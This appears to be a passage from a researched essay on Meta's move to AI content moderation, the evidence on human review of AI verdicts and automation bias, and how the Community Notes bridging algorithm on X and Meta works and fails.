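| Detecting fake celebrity accounts | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | How many genuine or parody accounts it removed |
| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Caught twice as much as review teams, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | What counted as a mistake |
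| Detecting fraudulent advertisements | Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% | How many honest ads it blocked |

Only the result for sexual solicitation covers both kinds of error. The tasks are also relatively favourable to software, because most of them depend on a fact outside the post, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity. These results provide little evidence about a case like the Pakistani politician's speech, where the difficulty was deciding whether a call for hangings was a threat or a figure of speech.

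Meta also said that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. These figures don't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

People would still make what Meta called the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those on appeals by users whose accounts it had disabled and on reports to the police. This fits the deferral rule, since more cases deserve a person's review when both kinds of error are more harmful. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta adds that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently done better than existing systems in all its tests.

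In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of the moderation cases that Meta would otherwise have sent to a person. The figure doesn't cover the rest of Meta's moderation.

Other outlets have described the same report's 90% figure in several ways. Hutchinson's headline gives it as a share of review staff, while the article beneath gives it as a share of all review tasks. According to Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of the report, Meta hoped to reduce requests for human review further by the end of the year, possibly by more than 90% for certain types of content. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also limits the figure to some content types. If those types made up 60% of all requests, a 90% cut in them would reduce the total by only 54%.

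The *Financial Times*'s sources said the change could save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's spending on AI. Meta denied that saving money was the purpose. The company had trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that Meta had also told staff to replace Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, with its own Muse Spark. After such a switch, the old thresholds need testing again.

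Some employees were already uneasy, saying the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, Meta was moving too fast, and it lacked adequate ways to measure performance. Meta rejected these criticisms.

The complaints grew sharper in November, when employees spoke to the *Guardian*. They described "skeleton teams" after layoffs that had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). They said the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes an employee who called the situation "really a mess" and had tried to contact teams that no longer existed.

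The *Guardian* also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase deserves an explanation, but it may be that the group looked harder or became better known. The totals also don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether software made the decisions.

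Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It denied political bias and said users could appeal. Meta had given the same two percentages in June, describing them as results of preliminary tests since March. Either later tests produced identical figures, or the company was still relying on the old ones.

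### How to judge between Meta and its employees

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts in every language. The new system is wrong about 8% in the well-served languages, which account for nine posts in ten, and about 15% in the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%

which is 13% lower than the human rate. Meta's average would be correct, and employees who handle the smaller languages would still see errors rise by half.

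The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the system makes. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 30% more decisions, total mistakes rise by about 13%. Employees and users would notice the increase, while the test would still show an improvement.

Meta's published figures give it some support. Precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by the middle of 2026, though it changed little on Facebook. Higher precision alone could mean only that Meta had become more cautious about removing posts, but the share of Facebook views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity also fell, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes this fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. These figures make a general collapse in the first half of 2026 unlikely. However, they are worldwide averages from Meta's own measurements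 and end several months before the employees spoke to the *Guardian*.

The employees have seen failures that an average can hide, and their accounts are good evidence that those failures happened. But the employees probably hear about the worst cases more than the routine ones, so their accounts are poor evidence of how often things go wrong.

A fair test would give the same posts to the AI system and to the reviewers it is replacing. It should concentrate on the kinds of posts Meta has stopped sending to people, because average performance on easy cases is weak evidence of performance on hard ones, and it should include posts the software left up. People independent of Meta would supply the reference labels without knowing either verdict, and the results would show wrongful removals and misses separately for each language and policy. Even then, if the software missed fewer violations in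 some language but wrongly removed more posts, the better choice would depend on the harm each kind of error does, so Meta would have to disclose how it weighs them.

Four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, ask for part of this in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcome the possible gains in languages with little data, but urge Meta to run regular audits and publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They also offer to have the Board assess the systems independently.

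With separate random samples for software and reviewers, such a test would need roughly 8,000 posts in each sample to confirm a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. If the failures that employees describe are as large as in the example above, with the error rate rising from 10% to 15% in a single language, about 700 posts in each sample would usually be enough to detect them.

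## What human review adds

Testing Meta's software and its reviewers separately on the same posts would show which is more accurate alone. It wouldn't show how reviewers decide when they see the software's verdict first, as they often do. They may catch the software's mistakes, approve them, or replace correct verdicts with wrong ones.

### Nineteen seconds a post

Tania Chatterjee led a study of moderators in India who judged posts from the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds for each item if they take no breaks. The Pakistani politician's speech ran for ten minutes, so a moderator working at that pace would have heard about 3% of it.

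Chatterjee watched moderators work over a shared screen. They took the quick cases first and left the complex ones for later. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also tended to accept automated flags on words and phrases, because judging the post themselves took longer. These were sensible ways to meet a quota, but they meant that the number of steps influenced what stayed online.

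The material can also harm reviewers. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok videos for three years, said in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) that her work included content involving terrorism, rape and self-harm. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Almost a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content daily scored nearly five points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month.

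A single survey can't prove that the content caused the distress, since people who are already unwell may find more of it distressing. But four in five of the company's moderators answered, so the results don't come only from an unhappy few. The job also suits some people better than the alternatives, as half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

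Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries, reports that confidentiality agreements silence many workers. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out how much time and support reviewers get.

Automation can spare people much of this material, but if software handles the easy cases, a larger share of the posts left for people will be hard to judge. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* argues that AI adds to moderators' burden because they must also correct its errors. EU-OSHA's *Behind the screen* recommends limits on exposure, adequate breaks and psychological support. These measures protect workers and probably improve their verdicts, but they reduce the number of posts each person can judge.

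### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a moderator overlooks a coded threat that the software didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it, as when a moderator removes a flagged post whose caption shows it is a news report.

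People also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, when they reject a verdict that was correct. The same reviewer can do both on one shift.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measures under-reliance and over-reliance separately. It measures under-reliance by how often people are still wrong when their AI assistant is right. For over-reliance, it takes the cases where the assistant is wrong and compares people who used it with people who worked alone. If the assisted group makes more mistakes, the assistant has misled them. The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI doesn't measure either problem, because they should agree whenever the AI is right.

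Another method, which Jain and colleagues credit to Schemmer and colleagues, gives two scores, which researchers can calculate by recording each person's answer before and after the machine's verdict appears. If a reviewer starts out wrong on 100 posts where the machine is right, and changes 70 of those answers, the first score is 70%. If the reviewer also starts out right on 50 posts where the machine is wrong, and keeps 30 of those answers, the second score is 60%. Someone who always followed the machine would score 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%.

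### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from spotting fake hotel reviews to making medical decisions. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

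*AutoAnalysis*, an update the same researchers published in October 2026, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results allow a comparison with AI working alone.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

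On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is demanding, because it depends on knowing which was better, and an operator may not know that in advance. But if a platform already knows that its software is more accurate than its reviewers, having them check every verdict could well make the results worse.

In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people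 were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

Some of the 2024 findings may not apply to current systems. In that analysis, neither explanations from the AI nor giving the person and the AI separate parts of a task made a significant difference. In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. These newer patterns are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents selected and read the papers for the update, and the researchers checked samples of 30. The gain for pairs in which the person is stronger may also become rarer, since better models leave fewer tasks where people have the advantage.

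### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

Jain and colleagues studied a task close to fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of runs that gave that verdict. People recruited through Prolific judged the same sentences.

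The AI matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, while individual people matched them 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among several people raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending only those sentences to people brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than the AI or people achieved alone.

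The researchers then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Most forms of help that included the AI's verdict didn't raise average accuracy significantly. When the AI was right, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning scored 84–86%, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the AI was wrong, the same display made raters significantly less accurate than working alone. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, but showing only the verdict had no significant effect on over-reliance.

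Showing raters only the search results and the selected quotations worked best, raising their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, raters scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Quotations give raters evidence to assess for themselves, whereas a fluent argument for a verdict may persuade them to accept it without doing so.

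When raters had this kind of help on the doubtful sentences, the combined system reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the raters came from the same pool and the assisted test took place later. In a further round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing these practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A platform that gives its experienced moderators a detailed AI verdict could therefore be making them less accurate, and it would need to retest the effect as they improve.

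The raters also had far more time than moderators usually get. In the assisted test behind the 91.3% figure, they spent about four minutes on each sentence, roughly 13 times as long as the moderators in India had. The experiment shows what people can add when they have time to read the evidence. It also concerned factual accuracy, and a quotation from a website can't settle other kinds of questions, such as whether a joke is harassment.

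### When readers get the AI's verdict

Readers who see an AI-written fact-check on a post are in a similar position to reviewers, but with less training. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by human fact-checkers.

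The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to see them, but the drop was not statistically significant. Human fact-checks also raised the equivalent measure for sharing by 9 points, while ChatGPT's made no significant difference.

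ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it labeled only three of the 20 true headlines as true and four as false, and was unsure about the other 13. When readers saw its judgments, their belief in the true headlines it had called false fell by about 13 points. Their belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, and their willingness to share them rose by 10, perhaps because they took "unsure" as a sign that the story could be true. Only two false headlines were rated unsure, so this result should be replicated before anyone designs a label based on it.

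The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. A system that can search for evidence should confirm many more true headlines, so it may well help readers overall. The experiment also compared mostly reliable human fact-checks with AI ones that were right about 21 headlines in 40, and some of the difference in results must come from that gap in quality. The readers' response to a mistaken verdict is more likely to persist with newer models, since practised raters in the DeepMind study also did worse when shown a newer AI's full verdict. A more accurate model will mislead people less often, but they may also check it less.

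### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, others stress that officials may depart from its advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All rest on the assumption that a person can recognise when the software is wrong.

Green argues that most evidence contradicts this assumption. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to jail people whom the software recommended releasing. Explanations can increase people's trust in incorrect advice. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check.

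The second part of the argument is that the rules let an agency answer doubts about an unreliable system by promising that a person will review its output. If the review doesn't work, the promise makes the system acceptable without making it safer. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the output instead of the managers who bought the software and set the workload. A social media company could answer doubts and shift blame in the same way by pointing to a moderator who has 19 seconds to review each post.

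Green also identifies a problem with some of the guidance, which treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. Officials could satisfy that guidance by disagreeing more often, but if they are poor at choosing when to disagree, the decisions will get worse.

This criticism is persuasive against rules that require a reviewer but set no requirements for the review. It is less convincing as a claim about what people can do. Green himself cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the DeepMind raters improved on the AI where its confidence was lowest. Human review can also serve purposes besides accuracy. Vargas Penagos lists several from earlier legal scholarship, including giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and slowing the process down. Reviewers need some time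 to do any of these properly, though.

Green would require agencies to prove that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to get public approval, before they adopt a system. Platforms could easily adopt the first requirement, but the second is harder to transfer because a company has no electorate. Platforms also shouldn't drop weak review without changing anything else, since many would then let the software act alone.

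### Conditions for effective review

The best reply to Green is that review can work under conditions that many workplaces don't provide. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an effective overseer needs "causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and fitting intentions". In content moderation, the reviewer must be able to change the outcome, be able to find out what matters about the post, be alert enough to think, and be trying to get the answer right. A heavy quota undermines the last three even if the reviewer has full power to overrule the AI.

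*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI that writes and tests software, turns similar conditions into things an organisation can measure. One is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. Reviewers must then do the whole job each time, so a platform might hide the verdict on only a random share of cases. It should also mix in some posts that the software didn't flag, because otherwise reviewers can guess the hidden verdict from the post being in the queue.

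Reviewers also need enough skill to do the task unaided, and more time than it takes a competent person. For a post in Urdu, that skill includes knowing Urdu and something about Pakistani politics.

Reviewers have to be able to use their authority to overrule the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that doing so should not harm the career of someone whose employer measures output. It also recommends that reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI. If only disagreement requires a written reason, agreement becomes the quick option, just as removal did on the platforms where it took two steps.

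Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. An organisation can plant cases that the machine is known to have judged wrongly, then tell reviewers which errors they missed. This keeps them practised at finding errors even when the machine makes few. Much of the evidence for these conditions comes from other kinds of work, so a platform that adopts them should check whether its moderators' verdicts improve.

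### How often reviewers overrule, and how often they are right

We can distinguish real review from a rubber stamp by measuring how often reviewers overrule the machine and how often they are right when they do. The first is easy to measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight.

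The number of mistakes that remain after review is

machine's mistakes − correct overrulings + wrong overrulings

Take 1,000 posts on which the machine makes 100 mistakes, and three different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Correct overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 4 | 1 | 97 |
| Reviews carefully | 80 | 18 | 38 |
| Overrules 100 posts at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |

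The careful reviewer and the random one overrule the machine about equally often, but the careful one removes most of the mistakes while the random one nearly doubles them. If missed violations and wrongful removals are equally bad, review helps only when more than half of the overrulings are right. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, restoring posts helps only when the reviewer is right more than 80% of the time, while removing posts that the machine left up helps as long as the reviewer is right more than 20% of the time.

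The same reviewer can also become harmful as the machine improves. The careful reviewer in the table catches 80% of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct verdicts. If a new model makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, this person will correct eight and introduce about 20, leaving about 22 mistakes instead of 10. The platform should then send the reviewer only the posts where the machine is more likely to be wrong.

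To find out whether the reviewer or the machine was right, a platform needs independent reference labels for a sample of the posts, as a fair test of Meta's software would. The sample must include posts on which the two agreed, because those contain every mistake missed by a reviewer who always agrees with the machine. Even the careful reviewer's 902 agreements include 20 mistakes. Planted errors give a quicker estimate of the share a reviewer catches, provided they are as hard to notice as real ones.

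The second figure means less when people disagree about the right verdict, as the Oversight Board and Khan did about the Pakistani speech. For such posts, a platform can report how often reviewers overrule the machine and who supplied the reference labels, but it can't claim that the resulting score measures only accuracy.

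## How a crowd of raters decides

A moderator usually judges a post alone, under a policy somebody else wrote. In Community Notes, a system on X that other platforms have copied, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, other volunteers rate those notes, and software uses the ratings to choose which notes everyone sees. No detailed policy defines a misleading post. In effect, a note is good enough if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so the formula that identifies those people matters about as much as a written rule would.

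### From Birdwatch to Meta

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch, with about 1,000 contributors. At first, a note succeeded if a large enough share of its ratings were favourable. In February 2021 Twitter raised that share from 50% to 84% and the minimum number of ratings from three to five, according to Poynter (2021). But a note could still reach 84% with support from only one political camp if that camp supplied most of the raters, and contributors did tend to approve notes by people on their own side. On 28 February 2022 Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Elon Musk bought the company later that year, renamed Birdwatch Community Notes and opened it to more countries.

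On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship". The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that professional fact-checkers reject that claim.

Meta built its version on X's published algorithm. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains that, besides who does the judging, notes differ from fact-checks in which posts they cover and how they affect reach. Fact-checkers can rate only checkable claims, and Meta exempts politicians' speech from fact-checking. Contributors can write a note on any public post except advertisements, including opinions and politicians' posts. Meta may show a post to fewer people after a fact-checker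 rates it false, but a note doesn't affect a post's reach.

### The formula

A contributor can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X's software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software then looks for numbers that reproduce all the recorded ratings as closely as possible, using the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where u is a rater and n is a note.

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
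- i_u is the rater's leniency, since some people call almost everything helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, meaning the approval that the other terms don't explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single positive or negative number. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If the signs differ, it goes down.

People who have liked and disliked the same notes end up with similar values of f, even though nobody tells the software about their politics. Among American users, these values roughly separate left from right, but Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, warn that they may also capture other kinds of disagreement.

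The software chooses the values that make the following total as small as possible, according to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part grows when predictions are wrong. The other two parts penalize large values, which keeps the software from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. For the same value, the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. For example, a value of 0.4 adds 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024 to the total if it is a note's helpfulness, but only 0.03 × 0.4² = 0.0048 if it is its viewpoint. When the raters' viewpoints can explain a note's popularity, the software therefore tends to use that explanation and give the note a low helpfulness value.

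*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic test for displaying a note: its helpfulness score, i_n, must be above 0.4, and its viewpoint score, f_n, must be between −0.5 and 0.5. A note that passes gets Helpful status. It also needs at least five ratings, and the software ignores people who have rated fewer than ten notes or whose ratings regularly conflict with the outcome. Meta told the Oversight Board that its own algorithm was too complex to give an exact number of ratings that a note needs.

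### Four notes

A simplified case shows what the formula does. Ignore the penalties, let μ be 0.5, and suppose that all raters are equally lenient, so that i_u is 0. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The formula then predicts an average rating of 0.5 + i_n − f_n on the left and 0.5 + i_n + f_n on the right. Setting these equal to the share of each side that approves the note gives

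i_n = (left approval + right approval) ÷ 2 − 0.5

f_n = (right approval − left approval) ÷ 2

| Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | i_n | f_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| 60% | 60% | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| 95% | 95% | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| 100% | 70% | 0.35 | −0.15 | No |

The equations don't include the size of each side. If 80% of raters are on the left, 80% of all raters approve of the first note, but its helpfulness is still 0. A party can't win by recruiting more members, as it could in the vote.

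The fourth note shows the drawback. Again, 80% of the raters lean left, and 94% of all raters approve the note, which would easily have passed Birdwatch's old test. It fails because 30% of the right-leaning raters, or 6% of the total, reject it. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, says the system gives partisans a veto over notes they don't like. That description fits this example, although the 6% may have noticed a real mistake.

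A display threshold below 0.4 would put notes on more misleading posts, but it would also show more notes that one side considers unfair.

### Few notes appear, and many disappear

Chuai and colleagues analysed 437,396 notes from X, with about 35 million ratings, up to the middle of 2024. X displayed 10.0% of the notes. It recalculates the scores as new ratings arrive, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their Helpful status and disappeared, which left about 7% of all the notes on display.

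Displaying a note seems to cause some of these losses. The number of ratings rose sharply once the public could see a note. Contributors who had usually agreed with its author added more favourable ratings, and those who had usually disagreed added more unfavourable ones. Notes about health or politics and notes on posts by influential people were more likely to disappear. Some of the lost notes were probably bad ones that a few early raters had let through, in which case the system was correcting itself, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell how many.

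Honest raters can also leave good notes hidden, because each of them sees only a few. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on invented notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In more realistic simulations, where fewer than 1% of the possible rater-note pairs had ratings, it hid more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition tested. Sparse ratings probably explain much of the difference, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

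Raters may also be dishonest. Truong and colleagues found that a small minority of raters acting together could keep helpful notes from appearing. Columbia Journalism Review found one attempt to influence ratings, in which the operator of a Telegram channel asked subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel's own posts. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine.

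Most of the false claims that NewsGuard collected from X about the American midterm elections of November 2026 had no note before the vote. The Straits Times reports that only 13 of the posts had notes and 93.1% had none, which implies a sample of just under 190. At least four false claims came from Musk, who says that the notes apply to everyone, including him. NewsGuard chose the posts and sells its own credibility ratings, so the exact percentage may not apply more widely.

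A post may show no note even though contributors wrote one. The Oversight Board cites research on misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. X never showed the notes to users in 74% of these cases.

### Accurate but late

Notes that reach Helpful status are usually accurate, at least on subjects that researchers can check. In a 2024 analysis of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were accurate. Notes about vaccines can cite a large body of medical evidence, so notes about immigration might be less accurate.

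Displayed notes also change what users do. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that users repost misleading posts less after a note appears, and that the people who wrote them are more likely to delete them. Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing a post's later spread with that of similar posts without a note.

How much a note helps depends heavily on when it appears. Bertani and colleagues give an average delay of 26 hours between post and displayed note, while about half of a post's reposts on X happen in the first six hours. If sharing keeps halving every six hours, 95% of reposts happen before the note appears, so even a note that stopped all further sharing would prevent only one repost in 20. Some notes appear much sooner than average and do more good. The Oversight Board also cites an analysis with an average delay of 65.7 hours, by which time almost no reposts would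 be left to prevent.

Delay was especially damaging during the riots that followed the murder of three children in Southport, England, in 2024. False claims about the killings helped drive attacks on mosques and on hotels housing asylum seekers. According to research cited by the Board, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts received a note. Ayalew and O'Sullivan, in *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, add that the notes were largely invisible to users during the riots.

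### Did the raters change?

A bridging algorithm gives contributors a reason to write notes that opponents can accept, so it might change how they behave as well as which notes succeed. Bertani and colleagues tested this by comparing the eight months before Twitter adopted one in February 2022 with the seven months after. Their samples contained 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

The researchers built a network of who had rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. Alignment, which measures how neatly contributors divide into two camps that approve of their own side and reject the other, fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Antagonism, the share of interactions that are negative, rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Contributors had become more critical of each other, but their criticism followed the divide between the two camps less closely.

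One possible reason for the extra criticism is that new contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving other people's notes ratings that match the eventual outcome. A rater may need to find only one obvious flaw to reject a note, but must check its sources to approve it properly.

It is less clear that the notes themselves got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. The formula's estimate of helpfulness didn't change significantly either.

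The comparison also can't prove that the algorithm caused the change in behaviour. Bertani and colleagues found the same pattern among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and notes about the war may have divided American contributors less neatly than notes about domestic politics.

### Does agreement across a divide track accuracy?

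The case for a bridging algorithm depends on the idea that a note is more likely to be right if people on both sides approve it. Goldman's ratio, which compares how likely someone is to agree with a claim if it is true versus false, shows when this should work.

Suppose a note corrects a Republican politician. A Democratic rater might approve it 95% of the time if it is accurate and 70% of the time if it is wrong, because the rater enjoys seeing the politician corrected. A Republican rater might approve it 50% of the time if it is accurate and 10% if it is wrong. The ratios are

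Democrat: 0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4

Republican: 0.50 ÷ 0.10 = 5

The Republican's approval is much better evidence, so the algorithm is right to require it. But the Republican's rejection is weak evidence against the note, because this rater also rejects half of the accurate ones. A system that needs approval from both sides should therefore show mostly accurate notes and hide many others that are just as accurate. This fits the evidence from X fairly well.

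The argument fails if both sides would make the same mistake, for example when Democrats and Republicans share a false belief about a foreign country.

Raters also judge whether a note is helpful rather than whether it is accurate, and a clear, polite note can be helpful without correcting anything. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms. About a quarter were political, and some of those corrected false claims by politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to do. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context, and approval from both sides doesn't make an opinion accurate.

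Chuai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small, politically balanced groups came close to the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. Participants rated what the researchers gave them, whereas Community Notes contributors choose which posts to write about and which notes to rate. They tend to write notes on posts by political opponents. The Oversight Board mentions research in which crowds were less accurate than professionals.

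Partisan differences in the results are hard to interpret because contributors choose which posts to target. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that contributors flag posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. If the gap appeared only in proposed notes, it could mean that more of the active writers were Democrats. Bias among raters is a poor explanation for the gap in displayed notes, since those needed approval from people who usually disagree. But bridging can't correct a shortage of notes about one party, because raters can only approve notes that somebody has written. Chuai and colleagues consider it an open question whether such gaps come from selection or from real differences in how much misinformation each side shares. Still, the gap undermines the hope that a crowd replacing fact-checkers would correct both parties' posts equally often.

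### Societies that don't divide in two

The formula describes each rater's viewpoint with one number. That may be enough where most arguments follow a left–right divide, but in many countries religion, language, ethnicity and caste divide people in different ways. The Oversight Board made this a central concern in its March 2026 advice to Meta on where not to introduce notes.

The software finds the single division among contributors that best explains their ratings, which may not be the division that causes violence. An expert told the Board that in a country with a strong liberal–conservative divide, contributors might rate notes mainly by whether the posts supported a particular football star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between the star's fans and critics, and that agreement would be little evidence of whether a political note was fair.

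Minorities face a particular danger, because two groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a third. Return to the simplified formula, and suppose that two large groups of equal size have viewpoints of −1 and +1 and together make up 96% of raters. A minority with a viewpoint of 0 makes up the other 4%. Somebody writes a note that repeats a slander about the minority. If 95% of each large group approves the note and every member of the minority rejects it, then f_n is 0 and

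i_n = 0.96 × 0.95 − 0.5 ≈ 0.41

so the software displays it. The Board received some evidence from a group of South Asian organisations that majorities dominate notes on X in India, although it admitted that it couldn't tell how general the problem was.

Experts told the Board that the algorithm could account for several divisions at once. That would help with the slander if the software could recognise the minority's viewpoint. But a note would then need approval across more divisions, so even fewer notes would probably appear, and they would take longer. Some experts thought the present design could still find useful agreement in a complicated society.

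Repressive states pose a different problem, because the algorithm can only bridge disagreements that people dare to express. If critics of the government stay away, the remaining raters may agree only because they support it. Contributors may also face retaliation if the authorities identify them. The Board recommended leaving such countries out of the first expansion until Meta could show that its privacy protections work. It also recognised that anonymous notes might let people challenge official accounts in places where they have few other ways to do so.

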